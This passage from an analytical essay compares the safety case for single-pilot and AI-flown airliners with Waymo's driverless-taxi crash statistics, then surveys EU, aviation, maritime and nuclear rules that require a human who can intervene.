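Pilots' unions treated the result as a victory. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots across Europe, believed that progress toward single-pilot airliners had stalled for now, Flyer reports. In its position paper, ECA cited the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of commercial pressure distorting design and certification, and asked for independent regulators and airline pilots to examine the risks.

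The international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) want a stricter standard than equivalence. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper they submitted to the UN's aviation agency in August 2025, they insist that any change must improve safety and not reduce it in any area, which would rule out a system that trades a loss in one situation for a gain in another. They also argue that the real aim of reducing crews is to cut labour costs, and that junior pilots learn their job by flying alongside experienced ones. The federations' members have jobs at stake, but the point about training is sound. If airlines remove the second pilot, they will need another way to pass on what captains know.

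Manufacturers argue that existing automation already allows one pilot to handle long stretches of the cruise. Rutten and colleagues list the design aims Airbus presented in 2022, which include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, giving the pilot more help with failures and making aircraft more resilient to abnormal events. Airbus had not explained how it would achieve these aims, so the researchers could not say whether they would be enough. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) lists Airbus, Embraer and Dassault among the organisations consulted, along with the pilots' associations, so the manufacturers had an opportunity to make their case. AFM, in *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts*, expects Airbus to continue its research.

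### The record of driverless taxis

The strongest evidence for replacing operators comes from roads, where Waymo's cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare accident rates directly. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
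|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals come from a standard calculation on the crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

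The company compiles these figures itself, but its researchers have published the method and earlier results in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks. A later paper analysed crashes by type over 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives that reduction as 96% and also reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

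The newest data show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, with 88 instead of 169, which is unsurprising because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

A study independent of Waymo found a smaller but still large advantage. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Driverless car companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers never mention. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes and judged that a human driver would probably have reported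 only 22% of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%, counting only chance variation in the 64 crashes. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. By city, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

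### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark describes the average driver, and Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. An attentive driver would be harder to beat. The right benchmark depends on the decision. If driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic, they replace its drunk drivers too, but a city considering a ban on human taxi drivers should compare the cars with sober professionals.

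Newer cars with automatic braking and similar aids are safer than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that accounted for this. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and still had 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

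Road types are harder to match. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes are usually less severe. Waymo leaves freeways out of its benchmark and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most. That adjustment is reasonable, but it can introduce error. The injury benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix. If the Phoenix figure applied in San Francisco, Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes there would be 66% instead of 90%.

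These objections could shrink the advantage considerably, but they are unlikely to eliminate it. For the advantage to disappear across all cities together, the injury benchmark would have to be more than five times too high.

The result is harder to extend to other systems. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so researchers can't calculate a meaningful crash rate for its competitors, and the test of Autoware shows how much worse a driving system can be. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal monitoring. Waymo's record also comes from a service with remote helpers, a restricted operating domain and managers who can suspend operations, so it is good evidence for replacing the driver but not for removing the helpers and managers too.

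### Why the argument works better on roads

Human drivers crash often, so a car that avoids their routine mistakes can handle strange situations worse than a human would and still be as safe overall. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark over 271.3 million miles. Poor handling of rare events would have to cause an extra serious crash about every five million miles to cancel that gain. The comparison already includes rare events in those miles that led to a crash involving a Waymo car.

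Most did not, partly because a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop. Stopping can cause harm that crash statistics miss, such as the delayed ambulance during the San Francisco power cut, but it seldom kills the passengers. The data also can't show what would happen in a disaster that hasn't happened yet, such as a major earthquake, when hundreds of cars could fail in the same way at once.

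Airline crews leave much less room for improvement. In the risk formula's worked example, an AI pilot that made no errors of its own would prevent 16 accidents in 100 million flights. The same flights include 10,000 dangerous disturbances, so a recovery rate 0.16 percentage points lower than the crew's would cancel that gain. The AI would also have to keep flying through each disturbance until it reached a runway.

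The evidence would also take far longer to collect. Waymo's comparison is convincing because human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance. For a comparable test, an AI system would have to make 290 million airline flights, the number in which today's crews would have 58 fatal accidents. That is seven and a half years of all the world's airline traffic.

Early failures would also do more harm. Rutten and colleagues note that European rules allow a single pilot in some small aircraft partly because an accident would kill fewer people. By the same logic, a regulator could let AI pilots start with small cargo aircraft over thinly populated areas. That would provide experience at an acceptable risk, but it would be little evidence of how safely they could fly an airliner with 300 passengers.

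### What the rules ask of people

Where nobody can prove that software is safe enough alone, lawmakers can require a human who can intervene. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does this for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI safety components in managing road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output, and bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The last requirement is hard to apply to a power grid, which can't safely stop.

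Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. However, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it adds AI rules under those laws.

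Aviation authorities have approached AI step by step. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and favours gaining experience with low-risk uses first. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Neither document sets out how an airline could replace its pilots with a learned controller.

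A legal right to intervene is of little use to someone who lacks the means to exercise it. *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), a World Economic Forum commentary by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, warns that the person officially responsible for a flight may lack the knowledge, time or control to change what happens. Yi proposes that regulators specify which decisions software may make alone, which need human confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency subject to later review. The third category comes closest to the authority that captains have now.

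Shipping regulators have been more explicit about who is in charge. While preparing a code for autonomous ships, member states of the International Maritime Organization agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but must be able to intervene when necessary. They planned a voluntary code for 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032.

In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI that base the degree of scrutiny on the consequences of a failure and the software's autonomy. Nuclear regulators also assign control to named, licensed people. American rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls of a working reactor. Section 50.54 of those rules lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would obviously protect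 people equally well, but a licensed senior operator has to approve the departure. A plant run entirely by software would have nobody to give that approval, so its owner would have to keep a senior operator on duty or persuade the regulator to let someone or something else give it.
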